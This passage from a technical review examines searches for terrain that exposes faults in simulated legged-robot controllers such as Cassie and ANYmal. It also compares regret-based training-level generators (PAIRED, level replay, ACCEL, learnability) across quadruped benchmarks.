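*f* = Σ mean(*p*j) − *α* · Σ std(*p*j) − *λ* · *u*

The first term adds up the average of each penalty *p*j over the 20 runs, so it measures how badly the robot walks. The second subtracts the sum of the penalties' standard deviations, weighted by *α* = 1, which favours terrain that causes the same trouble every time. The third subtracts *λ* = 2 times *u*, the share of runs without a collision. If no run ends in a collision, *u* is set to 0.

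Suppose the average penalties of a terrain add up to 8 and their standard deviations to 2. The score then depends on the number of collisions:

| Runs with a collision | *u* | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 0 | 6.0 |
| 5 of 20 | 0.75 | 4.5 |
| 1 of 20 | 0.95 | 4.1 |
| 0 of 20 | 0 (by rule) | 6.0 |

The formula doesn't reward falls themselves, since terrain that always causes a fall and terrain that never does both avoid the deduction. The collision descriptor puts these two kinds of terrain in different cells, so the search never compares them. Among terrains that cause falls, the third term gives higher scores to those that cause them reliably.

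The formula probably also favours slow failures over quick ones. Penalties add up until the pelvis hits the ground, so a robot that lurches along for 18 seconds before falling collects far more of them than one that trips after two seconds. If so, the archive underrepresents terrain that trips the robot immediately. Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues don't discuss this effect.

They did test the second term, by running the search once with *α* = 1 and once with *α* = 0. They saved the archive every 50 iterations and ran the robot 40 times on every terrain in it. The penalties varied much less from run to run with *α* = 1 than with *α* = 0, so the term works as intended.

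It also makes the search less likely to keep a rare, severe failure. If the robot crosses a terrain easily four times out of five and falls hard the fifth time, the terrain scores poorly because its average penalty is low and its spread is large. Yet the fall is a real fault that a short acceptance test could easily miss. Flageat and colleagues argue that no balance between performance and repeatability is best in general, and that the user has to choose one. An engineer debugging a controller needs failures that repeat, while someone deciding whether the robot is safe around people would want to see the rare ones too.

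In *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion*, Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues (2026) at ANYbotics, the company that makes ANYmal, give extra weight to rare failures when training controllers. They train a second neural network to predict how much unsafe behaviour lies ahead, such as extreme tilt or a shank hitting something. The network predicts 32 possible outcomes from mild to severe, and training concentrates on terrain where the two worst are bad. On one set of difficult simulated terrain, controllers trained this way failed in 4.8% of episodes, compared with 6.2% for the next best method. On a real ANYmal D, they had 63% fewer shank collisions.

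### What the search found

The Cassie search produced 930 terrains, which fill about 27% of the reachable cells. The average score levelled off early, but the archive was still growing slowly when the search ended, so a longer search would probably have added more terrains.

Cassie's pelvis hit the ground at least once in 20 runs on 598 of these terrains, but never on the other 332, which are more than a third of the archive. Some of those 332 contain real faults, while others may just be the hardest terrain the search could find for an easy cell.

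The robot can often cross even the 598 terrains without falling. Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues later tested a further-trained version of the controller on 180 terrains from the archive, and it fell in 25.7% of runs. If the proportion of terrains that can cause falls is the same among those 180 as in the whole archive, the robot fell in about 40% of its runs on such terrains. The original controller may have fallen more often, since it had less training.

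The paper describes two of Cassie's faults in detail. In one, the robot steps off a high platform and can't land properly. The other is the drift to one side on platforms of a specific width. A test that counts only falls could miss this drift, because it may not end in a fall. The archive has a separate descriptor for turning error, so terrain that causes a lot of it gets its own cell.

Repeating the search with a simulated ANYmal produced 1,129 terrains. ANYmal's thighs and shanks can hit things without ending the run, so the search used the number of collisions as a sixth penalty, with its own share, and dropped the yes-or-no descriptor. On one terrain, the robot walks along an obstacle with its front left and rear right legs on opposite sides, and its rear left shank hits the obstacle repeatedly. On another, an obstacle blocks the robot and it gets stuck.

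The size of an archive is a poor measure of the number of faults in the controller, because many terrains may expose the same one. The study also doesn't show how much the search contributes. The controller that fell in 25.7% of runs on searched terrain fell in 7.2% of runs on hard random terrain. At the lower rate, 4 million runs would produce almost 290,000 falls, so a tester doesn't need a search to collect falls. The search is worth the effort if it finds kinds of failure that random terrain misses, or finds the same kinds more reliably. To test this, the researchers could have filed 200,000 random terrains in the same grid and counted the filled cells. Without that experiment, it's unclear whether random terrain would also have revealed the heading drift.

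### Training on the terrain it found

Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues then used the archive for training. They continued training each robot's original controller in three ways, with the same number of episodes for each: on hand-made terrain only, on half hand-made and half hard random terrain, and on half hand-made and half searched terrain. They trained on 750 terrains from the archive and tested on different ones. Each test set had 180 terrains for Cassie and 300 for ANYmal, with 20 runs on each terrain.

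| Robot and test terrain | Trained on hand-made | Trained on half hard random | Trained on half searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassie, hand-made | 99.7% | 98.4% | 99.9% |
| Cassie, hard random | 92.8% | 98.2% | 99.0% |
| Cassie, searched | 74.3% | 87.6% | 95.7% |
| ANYmal, hand-made | 97.1% | 97.6% | 98.0% |
| ANYmal, hard random | 86.5% | 95.4% | 97.6% |
| ANYmal, searched | 59.8% | 87.6% | 91.4% |

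Controllers trained on searched terrain did best in every row, but most of the improvement came from training on hard ground of any kind. In tests on searched terrain, training on hard random terrain raised Cassie's success rate by 13.3 percentage points, and training on searched terrain added another 8.1. ANYmal's gains were 27.8 and 3.8 points. The researchers report one figure per controller, with no spread over repeated training runs, so a gap of 3.8 points could be due to chance.

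Only collisions of the pelvis or body count as failures here, so a robot that stops in front of an obstacle until time runs out counts as a success. The average rewards also reflect how well the robot follows its commands, and they show a clearer benefit for ANYmal. On searched terrain, its reward rose from 16.6 with hand-made training to 20.1 with hard random training and 23.3 with searched training. So training on searched terrain seems to have improved how ANYmal walks more than it reduced its falls.

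For Cassie, training on hard random terrain also lowered the reward on hand-made terrain from 32.7 to 29.7, while training on terrain found by search left it practically unchanged at 32.9.

The test on searched terrain is easier than it looks, because the training and test terrains come from the same archive. CMA-MAE finds new terrain by modifying terrain it already has, so a test terrain may closely resemble a training terrain. Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues acknowledge this risk and point to the results on hard random terrain, which are more convincing. There, the controllers trained on searched terrain beat even those trained on hard random terrain, by 0.8 points for Cassie and 2.2 for ANYmal.

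The archive also contains only terrain that the original controller handled poorly. A high score on it is evidence that retraining removed many of the old faults, but the retrained controller may have new faults on other terrain. A second search against the retrained controller could look for them, but the researchers don't report one.

The paper shows how two of the faults changed. Cassie now walks around the highest platform and drops from a lower one, and ANYmal climbs over the obstacle that used to block it. The paper doesn't report whether the heading drift disappeared.

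All of these results come from simulation, and nobody tried the terrain or the retrained controllers on a physical robot. Some of the searched terrain may also be impassable despite Cassie's success rate of 95.7%, since a robot can succeed without reaching the other side.

### Later searches against fixed controllers

Simulation takes up most of the computing time in such a search, and Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues suggest replacing many of the runs with a surrogate, a neural network that predicts their outcome. Bhatt, Fontaine and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Surrogate Assisted Generation of Environments*, had already done this for two benchmark tasks unrelated to legged robots. *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (2024) describes the procedure as two nested loops. In the inner loop, the search fills an archive using only the network's predictions. In the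 outer loop, the simulator checks a sample of that archive, and the network trains on the true results before the search starts again. The 2024 paper reports that the method worked well only when the network also predicted how often the agent would visit each part of the environment. For a walking robot, the network would also have to predict how much the outcome varies between runs.

Industry has also used search to test fixed software, though by changing obstacles instead of the ground. Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems*, tested ANYmal's navigation software, which plans a path and leaves the leg movements to a separate controller. Their search starts from a hand-made scene, such as a doorway or a narrow corridor, then moves, resizes and rotates the obstacles, favouring changes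 that bring the robot closer to a collision.

In a pilot study, Khatiri and colleagues generated scenes against one experimental navigation algorithm, which completed 40.3% of them. A newer algorithm completed 71.2% of the same scenes. This comparison is biased towards the newer algorithm because the search had only looked for scenes that trouble the older one, so they also generated a set against the newer algorithm. The same caution applies to any controller tested on terrain generated against a different one.

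ANYbotics then used the tool for six months. Its engineers generated scenes against the released version of their software and reran them on four candidates for the next version. The performance figures are confidential, but eight engineers reported in a survey that the tool found faults that manual tests had missed.

The closest successor that changes the ground is a program by He and colleagues that places bumps in front of a walking Go2. For humanoids, recent tests still use terrain that people chose in advance. The "stress test" in *SOLO* (2026) consists of 100 runs on one type of terrain at a fixed difficulty, with sensor noise and pushes switched off. In *Keep on Going* (2025), an adversary looks for weaknesses in a humanoid's controller during training, but it disturbs the robot and does not change the ground. After training, the robot made 20 attempts each on real stairs, slopes,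 gravel, sand and grass.

A fixed test can still locate faults if it is detailed enough. *Perceptive Behavior Foundation Model* (2026) reports a test of a finished humanoid controller on five behaviours and 11 terrains, with 30 attempts at each combination. The controller completed 94.0% of the 1,650 attempts and fell in 2.4%. Walking and dancing succeeded at least 97% of the time on every terrain, but running succeeded only 30% of the time on the tallest steps. The steepest slope in the test was only 13.5 degrees, though training had included slopes of up to 30 degrees.

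## Why maximize regret instead of falls?

A search that only looks for falls can succeed by building a one-metre wall, which would stop any controller. Limiting the size of each obstacle doesn't fully prevent this, because several permitted bumps can add up to an impassable hill. A much stricter limit would also remove terrain that a good controller could cross.

The same flaw can ruin training. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, trained a generator to minimise an agent's score in a maze, and it built mazes with unreachable goals. In another experiment, a generator applied extra torques to the joints of a simulated hopping robot. The researchers gradually raised the torque limit from a tenth of the robot's own strength to its full strength. The robot's score then dropped to zero and stayed there for the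 rest of training.

### Regret on three terrains

Dennis and colleagues proposed maximising regret instead. Write *V*(*π*, *θ*) for the average return of controller *π* on level *θ*, where the return is the total reward from one run. The regret of *π* on that level is

Regret(*π*, *θ*) = max over *π*′ of *V*(*π*′, *θ*) − *V*(*π*, *θ*)

where *π*′ ranges over all controllers for the same robot. Suppose a run earns 1 if the robot crosses the terrain and 0 if it doesn't, so that *V* is the probability of crossing. On impassable terrain *V*(*π*′, *θ*) is 0 for every controller, including the best one, and the regret is 0 − 0 = 0. Regret can't be lower than that, because *π* is itself one of the candidates. Impassable terrain therefore ranks last in the search, along with terrain that the tested controller already crosses as reliably as any controller could.

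| Terrain | Reference controller crosses | Tested controller crosses | Failure rate of tested controller | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 m wall | 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 0 |
| 15 cm step | 90% | 30% | 0.7 | 0.6 |

In this made-up example, a search for failures picks the wall and a search for regret picks the step.

Nobody knows how well the best possible controller would do on the step, so the table uses a reference controller instead. If the best controller could cross 95% of the time, the true regret would be 0.65. Regret measured against the reference is a lower limit on the true regret, as long as both success rates come from enough runs.

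### How PAIRED estimates regret

Dennis and colleagues call their method PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design). It belongs to unsupervised environment design (UED), a family of training methods in which a teacher proposes levels based on how a student performs. PAIRED trains three neural networks together: a generator that proposes levels, a protagonist that is the controller the researchers want to train, and an antagonist that serves as the reference.

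1. The generator proposes a level.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt it several times.
3. The program estimates the regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. The learning algorithm updates all three networks. The generator and the antagonist receive the regret as their reward, and the protagonist receives the regret with its sign reversed.

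If the regret estimate for the 15 cm step is 0.6, the generator and the antagonist each get a reward of +0.6 and the protagonist gets −0.6. For the wall, all three get 0, so the generator is not rewarded for proposing it.

Dennis and colleagues argue that maximizing regret also keeps the levels from becoming too hard too soon. If the reward includes a bonus for speed, the antagonist earns more on an easier level. Suppose it earns 0.95 on a low step and 0.85 on a high one, and the protagonist fails on both. The low step then gives the higher regret, so the generator moves on to higher steps only after the protagonist has learned to cross the low one.

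Using the antagonist's best run makes the regret estimate too high when outcomes vary. Suppose the two controllers are identical, each crosses a level 30% of the time, and each makes four attempts. The antagonist has a 76% chance of at least one crossing, so the estimated regret averages 0.76 − 0.30 = 0.46, although the antagonist is no better. This error matters for legged robots because their results on rough ground vary a lot from run to run.

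Because impassable terrain scores 0, a generator whose first levels are nearly all impassable can't learn which changes would help. Dennis and colleagues think this is why another maze encoding they tried did so badly. Agents solved mazes with an average path length of about 2 under that encoding, compared with about 15 under the one the researchers kept.

On two hand-designed mazes, agents trained with PAIRED reached the goal in 40% and 18% of trials. Agents trained against the score-minimising generator reached it in 10% and 0%, and agents trained on random mazes never reached it.

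### What the guarantee assumes

Under certain conditions, the protagonist in PAIRED provably ends up with a minimax-regret policy, meaning a controller whose largest regret on any level is as small as possible. In an example from Dennis and colleagues, one controller scores 0 on both of two levels, while another scores 100 on the first level and −1 on the second, where success is impossible. Choosing by worst score would favor the first controller, although it never succeeds. Minimax regret favors the second, because its largest regret is only 1, compared with 100 for the first.

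The proof assumes that training has reached a Nash equilibrium, in which none of the three networks could do better by changing alone. It also assumes that the generator and the antagonist couldn't do better by changing together. The generator and antagonist then act as one player against the protagonist in a zero-sum game, and a standard theorem about such games gives the result.

The second assumption is necessary. Suppose the generator always proposes a wall and both controllers always stand still. The antagonist gains nothing by learning to walk, because it only meets the wall, and the generator gains nothing by proposing flat ground, because neither controller would cross it. None of the three can do better by changing alone, yet the protagonist can't walk. If the generator switched to flat ground and the antagonist learned to walk at the same time, the regret would rise to 1.

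Without the second assumption, Dennis and colleagues can prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level. This result holds in the example above but is worthless there, because both score 0 on every level. The proof also doesn't guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium.

### Storing levels instead of learning to generate them

The generator in PAIRED is hard to train, because the best levels change whenever the protagonist improves. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, show that it can be better to draw levels at random and keep the useful ones. This method, called prioritized level replay, switches at random between two activities:

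- Draw a new level, run the controller on it, and store the level if its estimated regret is among the highest so far.
- Pick a stored level, train on it, and update its estimated regret.

High-scoring levels come up more often. So do levels with old scores, since a score goes out of date as the controller improves.

The original version trains the controller on both new and stored levels. Jiang and colleagues' robust variant trains only on stored levels and uses new ones just for scoring. They prove that this gives a minimax-regret policy at a Nash equilibrium, though they can't guarantee that training reaches one. In a car-racing simulation, the robust variant did better than the original on unfamiliar tracks with half as many network updates.

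PAIRED did poorly in the same simulation. Its generator produced tracks that happened to suit the antagonist, and training on them left the protagonist driving badly even on simple tracks. The tracks also became simpler over time. In mazes, both versions of level replay beat PAIRED with less than a tenth of the training.

Random drawing works less well when levels have many parameters, because useful levels become rare. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduced ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels), which adds a third activity. After training on a stored level, ACCEL makes a few random changes to it, runs the controller on the result without training, and stores the new level if its score is high enough. Small changes accumulate, so obstacles can grow from almost nothing into ones that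 random drawing would seldom produce.

ACCEL relies on similar levels having similar regret. This is often true of terrain, but not in simulators that turn steep ramps into walls, where a one-centimetre edit can make an easy level very hard.

### Estimating regret without a reference controller

Level replay and ACCEL have no antagonist. They estimate regret from the critic, a second network that learns during training to predict how much reward the controller will still collect. The usual estimate is the positive value loss:

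PVL = (1/*T*) · Σ*t* max( Σ*k*≥*t* (*γλ*)^(*k*−*t*) · *δ*k , 0 )

*T* is the length of the run, and *δ*ₖ measures how much better step *k* turned out than the critic had predicted. The factors *γ* and *λ* lie between 0 and 1 and give less weight to later steps. The formula adds up the weighted *δ* values from each step onwards, replaces negative totals with 0, and averages the results over the run. A high average means that the controller did better than the critic predicted, so it may still be able to improve.

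In a simplified case, the critic makes only one prediction, at the start, and a crossing again earns 1. The tested controller crosses the 15 cm step 30% of the time, so an accurate critic predicts 0.3. Each crossing exceeds that prediction by 0.7 and scores 0.7, while each fall scores 0, so the average score is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

Now suppose the critic can't distinguish between levels and always predicts 0.5. The step then scores 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, while a level that the controller crosses every time scores 0.5. With this critic, the score rises with the success rate, so training concentrates on levels the controller has already mastered. To guard against this on their quadrupeds, Gilewicz and colleagues gave the critic 25 measurements of the ground height, which help it distinguish between terrains, although the controllers themselves are blind.

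Jiang and colleagues also tried an estimate called maximum Monte Carlo, which subtracts the critic's prediction from the controller's best return so far on that level. With an accurate critic, the step scores 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. But if the controller has never crossed a level, its best return is 0, and the level scores the same as a wall.

### Results on BipedalWalker

Before researchers tried these methods on simulated quadrupeds, they compared them on BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot in a two-dimensional world, where it can't turn or fall sideways. The robot receives 24 measurements, including distances to the ground ahead, and controls four motors. It loses 100 points if it falls, and an average score of 300 counts as solving a course.

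POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer), published in 2019 by Rui Wang, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley, set the early standard. It maintains a population of terrains and controllers, mutates the terrains, and sometimes moves a controller from one terrain to another. It keeps only terrains on which the return is between 50 and 300, which excludes those that are too hard or too easy. This filter serves part of the purpose of regret in PAIRED, but someone has to choose the two limits by hand for each robot and reward.

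POET found and solved levels that combined high stumps, wide gaps and very rough ground. Parker-Holder and colleagues report that POET couldn't create such levels by mutation alone and depended on moving controllers between terrains. POET produces specialists, each trained for a particular level, so its results don't show that one controller can handle all the levels.

Parker-Holder and colleagues trained single controllers to handle the full range of terrain. Eight parameters set the allowed sizes of stumps, stairs and gaps, the number of stairs, and the roughness of the ground. ACCEL started with tiny obstacles, and each edit made three small changes, each to one parameter. Raising the limit on stump height from its starting value to its maximum, for example, took at least 23 changes. The table shows the average return over six test courses, with ten training runs per method.

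| Training levels | Average return |
|---|---|
| Generator that minimises the controller's score | −6 |
| PAIRED | −3 |
| Random | 61 |
| Robust level replay | 103 |
| ACCEL, starting from random levels | 141 |
| ACCEL, starting from easy levels | 203 |

PAIRED did much worse than random levels and hardly better than the generator that ignores passability, so a sound definition of regret wasn't enough to make the method work. ACCEL did best, but it lost about 60% of its advantage over level replay when it started from random levels. Parker-Holder and colleagues suggest that many levels were too hard to be useful, and that controllers trained on them may have learned to avoid the penalty for falling by not walking.

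On new levels that combined all three extreme obstacles, ACCEL controllers succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 1% for level replay. On six terrain settings that POET had solved, their average success rate ranged from 0% to 12%. This comparison favours POET, because its specialists had to solve only one fixed version of each setting, while the ACCEL controllers faced a new version every time. ACCEL used far less simulation than POET, though the paper gives the amount as under 0.5% of POET's total in one place and under 0.05% in another.

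Researchers still use ACCEL's version of the task, for example in *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In all of these studies, the levels came from controllers that were still training, and nobody used the levels to look for faults in a finished controller.

### Do the estimates measure regret?

The simplified critic above suggests that estimated regret could follow the success rate. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, found something close to this in a simulated wheeled robot that has to reach a goal without hitting walls. For one trained controller, they collected 2,500 levels spread evenly over success rates from 0 to 100% and computed the usual scores for each. Maximum Monte Carlo rose slightly with the success rate and was unrelated to how much the controller could still learn. Positive value loss did a little better, but it varied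 so much that it often gave high scores to levels the controller had already solved.

The stored levels had the same problem. Averaged over training, controllers succeeded on 84 to 85% of the levels stored by level replay and 94 to 97% of those stored by ACCEL. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the critic predicts poorly because the robot sees so little of its surroundings.

They propose a simpler score called learnability, *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the controller's success rate on a level. The first factor is the chance that a run gives the controller a success to learn from, and the second is how much room it has to improve. On the 15 cm step, learnability is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. This matches the positive value loss with an accurate critic, but learnability can be computed without one. It peaks at 0.25, when the success rate is 50%, and is 0 on both flat ground and the wall.

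To use the score, Rutherford and colleagues regularly run the current controller on thousands of random levels and train on those with the highest learnability. The levels they selected had an average learnability of 0.22, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 for those stored by the older methods. Controllers trained this way were more reliable on their worst levels in all four navigation and puzzle tasks tested. None of the tasks involved walking, and the score applies only where each run clearly succeeds or fails.

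An experiment by Rutherford and colleagues suggests that the older methods failed because they estimated regret poorly, not because regret is a bad objective. In the wheeled-robot task, a program can check whether a path to the goal exists, so unsolvable levels can be removed. Failure rate is close to true regret on the remaining levels, and scoring them by it worked about as well as scoring by learnability. The same score worked poorly when unsolvable levels were left in.

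### Objections to regret

An antagonist that fails on passable terrain makes it look impassable. If it can't cross the 15 cm step either, the estimated regret is 0, and the search discards a level that could have exposed a fault. Dennis and colleagues worried that an antagonist that stops improving would hold back the whole method, so they tried choosing the best performer from a group of agents. This worked worse than a fixed antagonist, possibly because the generator and the antagonist could no longer adapt to each other. The problem is less serious for a tester, because any level the antagonist crosses is definitely passable. When the antagonist fails, the tester can train a new controller on that level alone to find out whether it is passable.

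Some regret can't be reduced, however good the controller is. Two levels can feel identical to a blind robot until its next step, when one has a gap it must jump over and the other has a low beam it would hit if it jumped. A controller that always jumps is perfect on the level with the gap, and one that never jumps is perfect on the level with the beam, but no blind controller can be perfect on both. Regret compares the robot with the best controller for each level separately, so it will always be high on at least one of them.

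In training, this can keep a method working on levels where the controller has nothing left to learn. Beukman, Coward and colleagues point out in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) that a minimax-regret policy only has to keep its regret on other levels at or below its regret on the worst ones. If the worst regret is stuck at 0.5, the policy may also have a regret of 0.5 on levels where it could easily do better. Their method trains until regret on the worst levels stops falling, then preserves the controller's behaviour on those levels while training on the rest. A tester can avoid much of the problem by using one reference controller on every level, with the same sensors as the tested controller, so that both face the same uncertainty about what lies ahead.

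The reward can also distort the regret estimate. BipedalWalker deducts 100 points for a fall, so the best thing to do in front of an impassable wall is to stand still. A controller that tries to climb the wall and falls scores about 100 points less than one that stands still, so its regret is about 100 instead of 0. Trying to climb is arguably a fault, but not one the search is meant to find.

Dennis and colleagues state a condition under which serious faults produce the highest regret. The gap between the worst success and the best failure must be larger than both the spread of returns among successes and the spread among failures. Suppose successes earn 250 to 300 points and failures earn between −100 and 0. A controller that always fails on passable terrain then has a regret of at least 250, compared with at most 100 on impassable terrain and at most 50 for crossing too slowly.

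Rewards for legged robots often break this condition. If the reward is mainly for following the commanded speed, a robot that falls after 18 of 20 seconds may score higher than one that crosses slowly and safely. The simplest solution is to give 1 for a crossing and 0 for anything else, as in the three-terrain example. But then a near-fall scores the same as an easy crossing, so near-falls can no longer guide the search towards a fault. A tester could search with the detailed reward and use the crossing rate to confirm what the search finds.

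### Testing a frozen controller

If the tested controller *π* no longer learns, the three-way game in PAIRED becomes an ordinary search for the level *θ* and the reference controller *π*A that maximise

*V*(*π*A, *θ*) − *V*(*π*, *θ*)

The result no longer depends on an equilibrium, although the search can still miss the best answer. The generator also can't raise regret the way it did in the car-racing simulation, by causing the protagonist to learn poor behavior.

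Most of the scores used in training are unsuitable for this search. Positive value loss and maximum Monte Carlo both require a critic, which a tester may not have. Learnability requires only the success rate, but it misses the most serious faults. Suppose the reference crosses a 20 cm step 90% of the time and the tested controller never does. The regret is 0.9, but the learnability is 0 × 1 = 0, the same as for an impassable wall. A score of zero makes sense in training, because a controller that never succeeds has little to learn from, but a test search should find this step.

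The tester therefore needs a real reference controller for the same robot. Parker-Holder and colleagues used a similar reference to find out how much better their BipedalWalker controllers could be. On the hardest standard course, ACCEL controllers averaged 236 points, where 300 counts as a solution. A controller trained on that course alone reached 239. The regret was therefore 3 points relative to this specialist, compared with 64 relative to a score of 300, though a better training method might still have reached 300.

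Running a second, reference controller on every level doubles the simulation time. A regret version of the Cassie search by Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues would take about 16 hours instead of 8. The tester could save time by running the reference controller only on levels that are about to enter the archive. An archive would still be useful, because a search that only maximises regret could return many versions of the same fault.

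The tester should also rerun the levels the search selects. Suppose two controllers each cross half the time on all 200,000 levels, so the true regret is always 0. With 20 runs per controller on each level, the estimated regret would still reach 0.5 on about 220 levels by chance. Rerunning those levels would remove nearly all the false alarms.

Published results allow a rough calculation of regret for legged robots. On searched terrain, Cassie's success rate was 74.3% after extra training on hand-made ground and 95.7% after extra training that included searched ground. With the second controller as the reference, the first has an average regret of about 0.21. The same calculation for ANYmal gives 0.32. So the robots could have avoided many of these falls. But success here only means that the robot didn't fall, so the figures don't prove that the terrain is passable. The researchers also compared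 the controllers after the search had ended, and regret played no part in choosing the terrain.

Rutherford and colleagues come closer to the full procedure, though not with a walking robot. They run a finished controller ten times on each of 10,000 random levels that a program has confirmed to be solvable, and pick out the levels with the lowest success rates. They then run it again on those levels and report the new success rate, so that bad luck in the first runs doesn't distort the result. They don't search for worse levels beyond the random sample. A legged version would also need another way to confirm that terrain is passable, because a clear path on a map doesn't guarantee that a robot can keep its balance along it.

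Gilewicz and colleagues use regret to choose training levels for legged robots. On four of their five quadrupeds, plain PAIRED was never among the best methods. However, it's unclear whether anyone has published a search that maximises regret against a frozen legged controller.

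## Do regret-based generators work on simulated quadrupeds?

ACCEL beat every method it was compared with on the two-dimensional BipedalWalker. On simulated quadrupeds it is among the better methods, but a curriculum of increasing difficulty like the one engineers already use does about as well, and PAIRED is rarely competitive. The quadruped results come from a preprint by Gilewicz and colleagues, who know of no other benchmark that tests these methods on three-dimensional legged robots under one protocol. Other comparisons are narrower. *GACL* (2025), for example, compares its own quadruped curriculum with three alternatives.

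The benchmark measures how well controllers walk after training on a generator's terrain, not how well that terrain exposes faults in a finished controller.

### Fourteen ways to choose training terrain

The five robots are W01-TEK, Go1, Go2, Google's Barkour and Spot. Gilewicz and colleagues trained each robot with fourteen curricula and repeated every combination with five random seeds, for a total of 350 runs. The curricula are:

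- three kinds of randomisation, which draw levels from the full range (plain), shrink every level to a tenth of full difficulty (easy), or give each level its own random difficulty (mixed);
- the difficulty ladder;
- two kinds of level replay, which store the 4,000 highest-scoring random levels and score them by positive value loss or by learnability;
- four versions of ACCEL, which edits stored levels and takes its new ones from the easy generator;
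- four versions of PAIRED, including one that replaces the learned generator with ACCEL's stored and edited levels.

Everything else stays the same. Each controller is a blind neural network of the same design, trained with the same algorithm, with 32 copies of the robot on each of 256 levels at a time. A run lasts 300 million simulation steps for W01-TEK and a billion for the other robots. Steps used only to score levels count towards this total, but the steps of PAIRED's antagonist don't, so PAIRED simulates twice as many steps.

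### How the benchmark measures success

A run succeeds if the robot never falls and ends at least one metre, scaled to its size, from where it started. Spot has 15.6 seconds to do this, and the other robots have 6. Turning commands can make even a perfect walker fail this test, so it is better to compare success rates with the rate on flat ground than with 100%. Go1 controllers trained on the ladder succeed 68.6% of the time on flat ground and 62.3% on random levels at a quarter of full difficulty, a drop of about 6 percentage points. The drop is about 31 points for controllers trained with plain randomisation.

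The researchers test each controller on 2,048 random levels at a quarter and at half of full difficulty, and on another 2,048 at full difficulty. They also test it on a held-out set with seven kinds of terrain: stairs up, stairs down, slopes up, slopes down, trenches, waves and random blocks. Each kind comes in four strengths, with 64 versions per strength.

This held-out terrain has the same kinds of features as the training levels: stairs, slopes, trenches and blocks. The training levels usually mix these together, while the held-out set presents them one at a time and sometimes makes them larger. Its tallest upward steps are 8 cm, compared with 5 cm in training, and its widest trenches are 20 cm, compared with 6 cm.

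Gilewicz and colleagues compare methods by forming a "top group" for each robot and set of levels. The group contains the method with the best average and every method that isn't significantly worse according to Welch's t-test. This test divides the difference between two averages by the uncertainty caused by variation between seeds. Five robots and four sets of levels give 20 top groups.

Being in a top group means only that the data don't rule out a tie with the best method, so a method can be included because its results are inconsistent. On W01-TEK's easiest random levels, the best method averages 91.2%. Easy randomisation averages 90.2% but is outside the top group, because its five seeds all scored nearly the same and the one-point gap is therefore statistically clear. A version of PAIRED is in the group with an average of only 70.3%, because its standard deviation is 26.4 points.

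### The ladder and ACCEL are about even

Each cell below shows two success rates in per cent, first on random levels at a quarter of full difficulty, then on held-out terrain.

| Training levels | W01-TEK | Go1 | Go2 | Barkour | Spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain randomisation | 84.5 / 52.5 | 34.9 / 30.2 | 20.0 / 20.4 | 20.9 / 22.3 | 14.9 / 9.9 |
| Easy randomisation | 90.2 / 55.4 | 61.6 / 38.6 | 33.2 / 23.8 | 59.5 / 28.3 | 14.1 / 8.0 |
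| Difficulty ladder | 87.7 / 58.9 | 62.3 / 45.8 | 34.1 / 27.7 | 60.1 / 42.8 | 16.5 / 11.9 |
| ACCEL | 90.5 / 57.5 | 53.7 / 45.1 | 27.8 / 33.4 | 54.7 / 38.3 | 17.4 / 17.1 |
| PAIRED | 81.7 / 50.4 | 28.9 / 37.3 | 11.3 / 10.0 | 23.0 / 27.1 | 17.6 / 14.9 |

The ladder appears in 13 of the 20 top groups, ACCEL in 11, PAIRED in one, and plain randomisation in none. PAIRED's one appearance is for Spot's easiest random levels, where all fourteen methods are within 3.8 points of each other. PAIRED also takes 1.8 to 1.9 times as long to train as the methods without an antagonist.

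The 13 to 11 count overstates the ladder's lead. Averaged over the five robots, the ladder and ACCEL have the same rank on the easiest random levels (4.0), and ACCEL ranks slightly higher on held-out terrain (3.0 against 3.4). The ladder is simpler, since it stores no levels and computes no regret, which is a good reason to choose it when the two tie. PAIRED beats plain randomisation on held-out terrain for Go1, Barkour and Spot, so it isn't the worst method everywhere.

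On Go1, Go2 and Barkour, the method with the best average on the easiest random levels isn't the best on held-out terrain. Some of these changes are small, as on Barkour, where the ladder leads on random levels and is also in the top group on held-out terrain. Others are too large to dismiss. Easy randomisation and the ladder are practically tied on Go1's random levels but 7.2 points apart on held-out terrain. Learnability replay solves only 31.1% of Barkour's random levels, about half as many as easy randomisation, but has the best held-out result of all fourteen methods, 45.2%.

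### Choosing levels or just making them easy?

Unlike plain randomisation, ACCEL selects levels according to the controller's performance, and its new levels are easy. Easy randomisation separates the effects of these two differences by using ACCEL's generator of easy levels without selecting among them. Its levels stay at a tenth of full difficulty throughout training, so it isn't really the "easy start" that the paper's title describes.

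On random levels, easy terrain accounts for most of the improvement. It adds about 27 points on Go1 and 39 on Barkour, and both results are higher than ACCEL's. ACCEL may be at a disadvantage because it uses about a fifth of its budget to score levels, and the controller doesn't learn during scoring.

The benchmark also tests selection without easy levels. Robust level replay draws levels from the same full range as plain randomisation but trains only on those with the highest estimated regret. It solves 45.9% of random levels for Go1 and 33.5% for Barkour, about 11 and 13 points more than plain randomisation. These gains from selection are much smaller than those from easy terrain, and the other three robots show no significant improvement.

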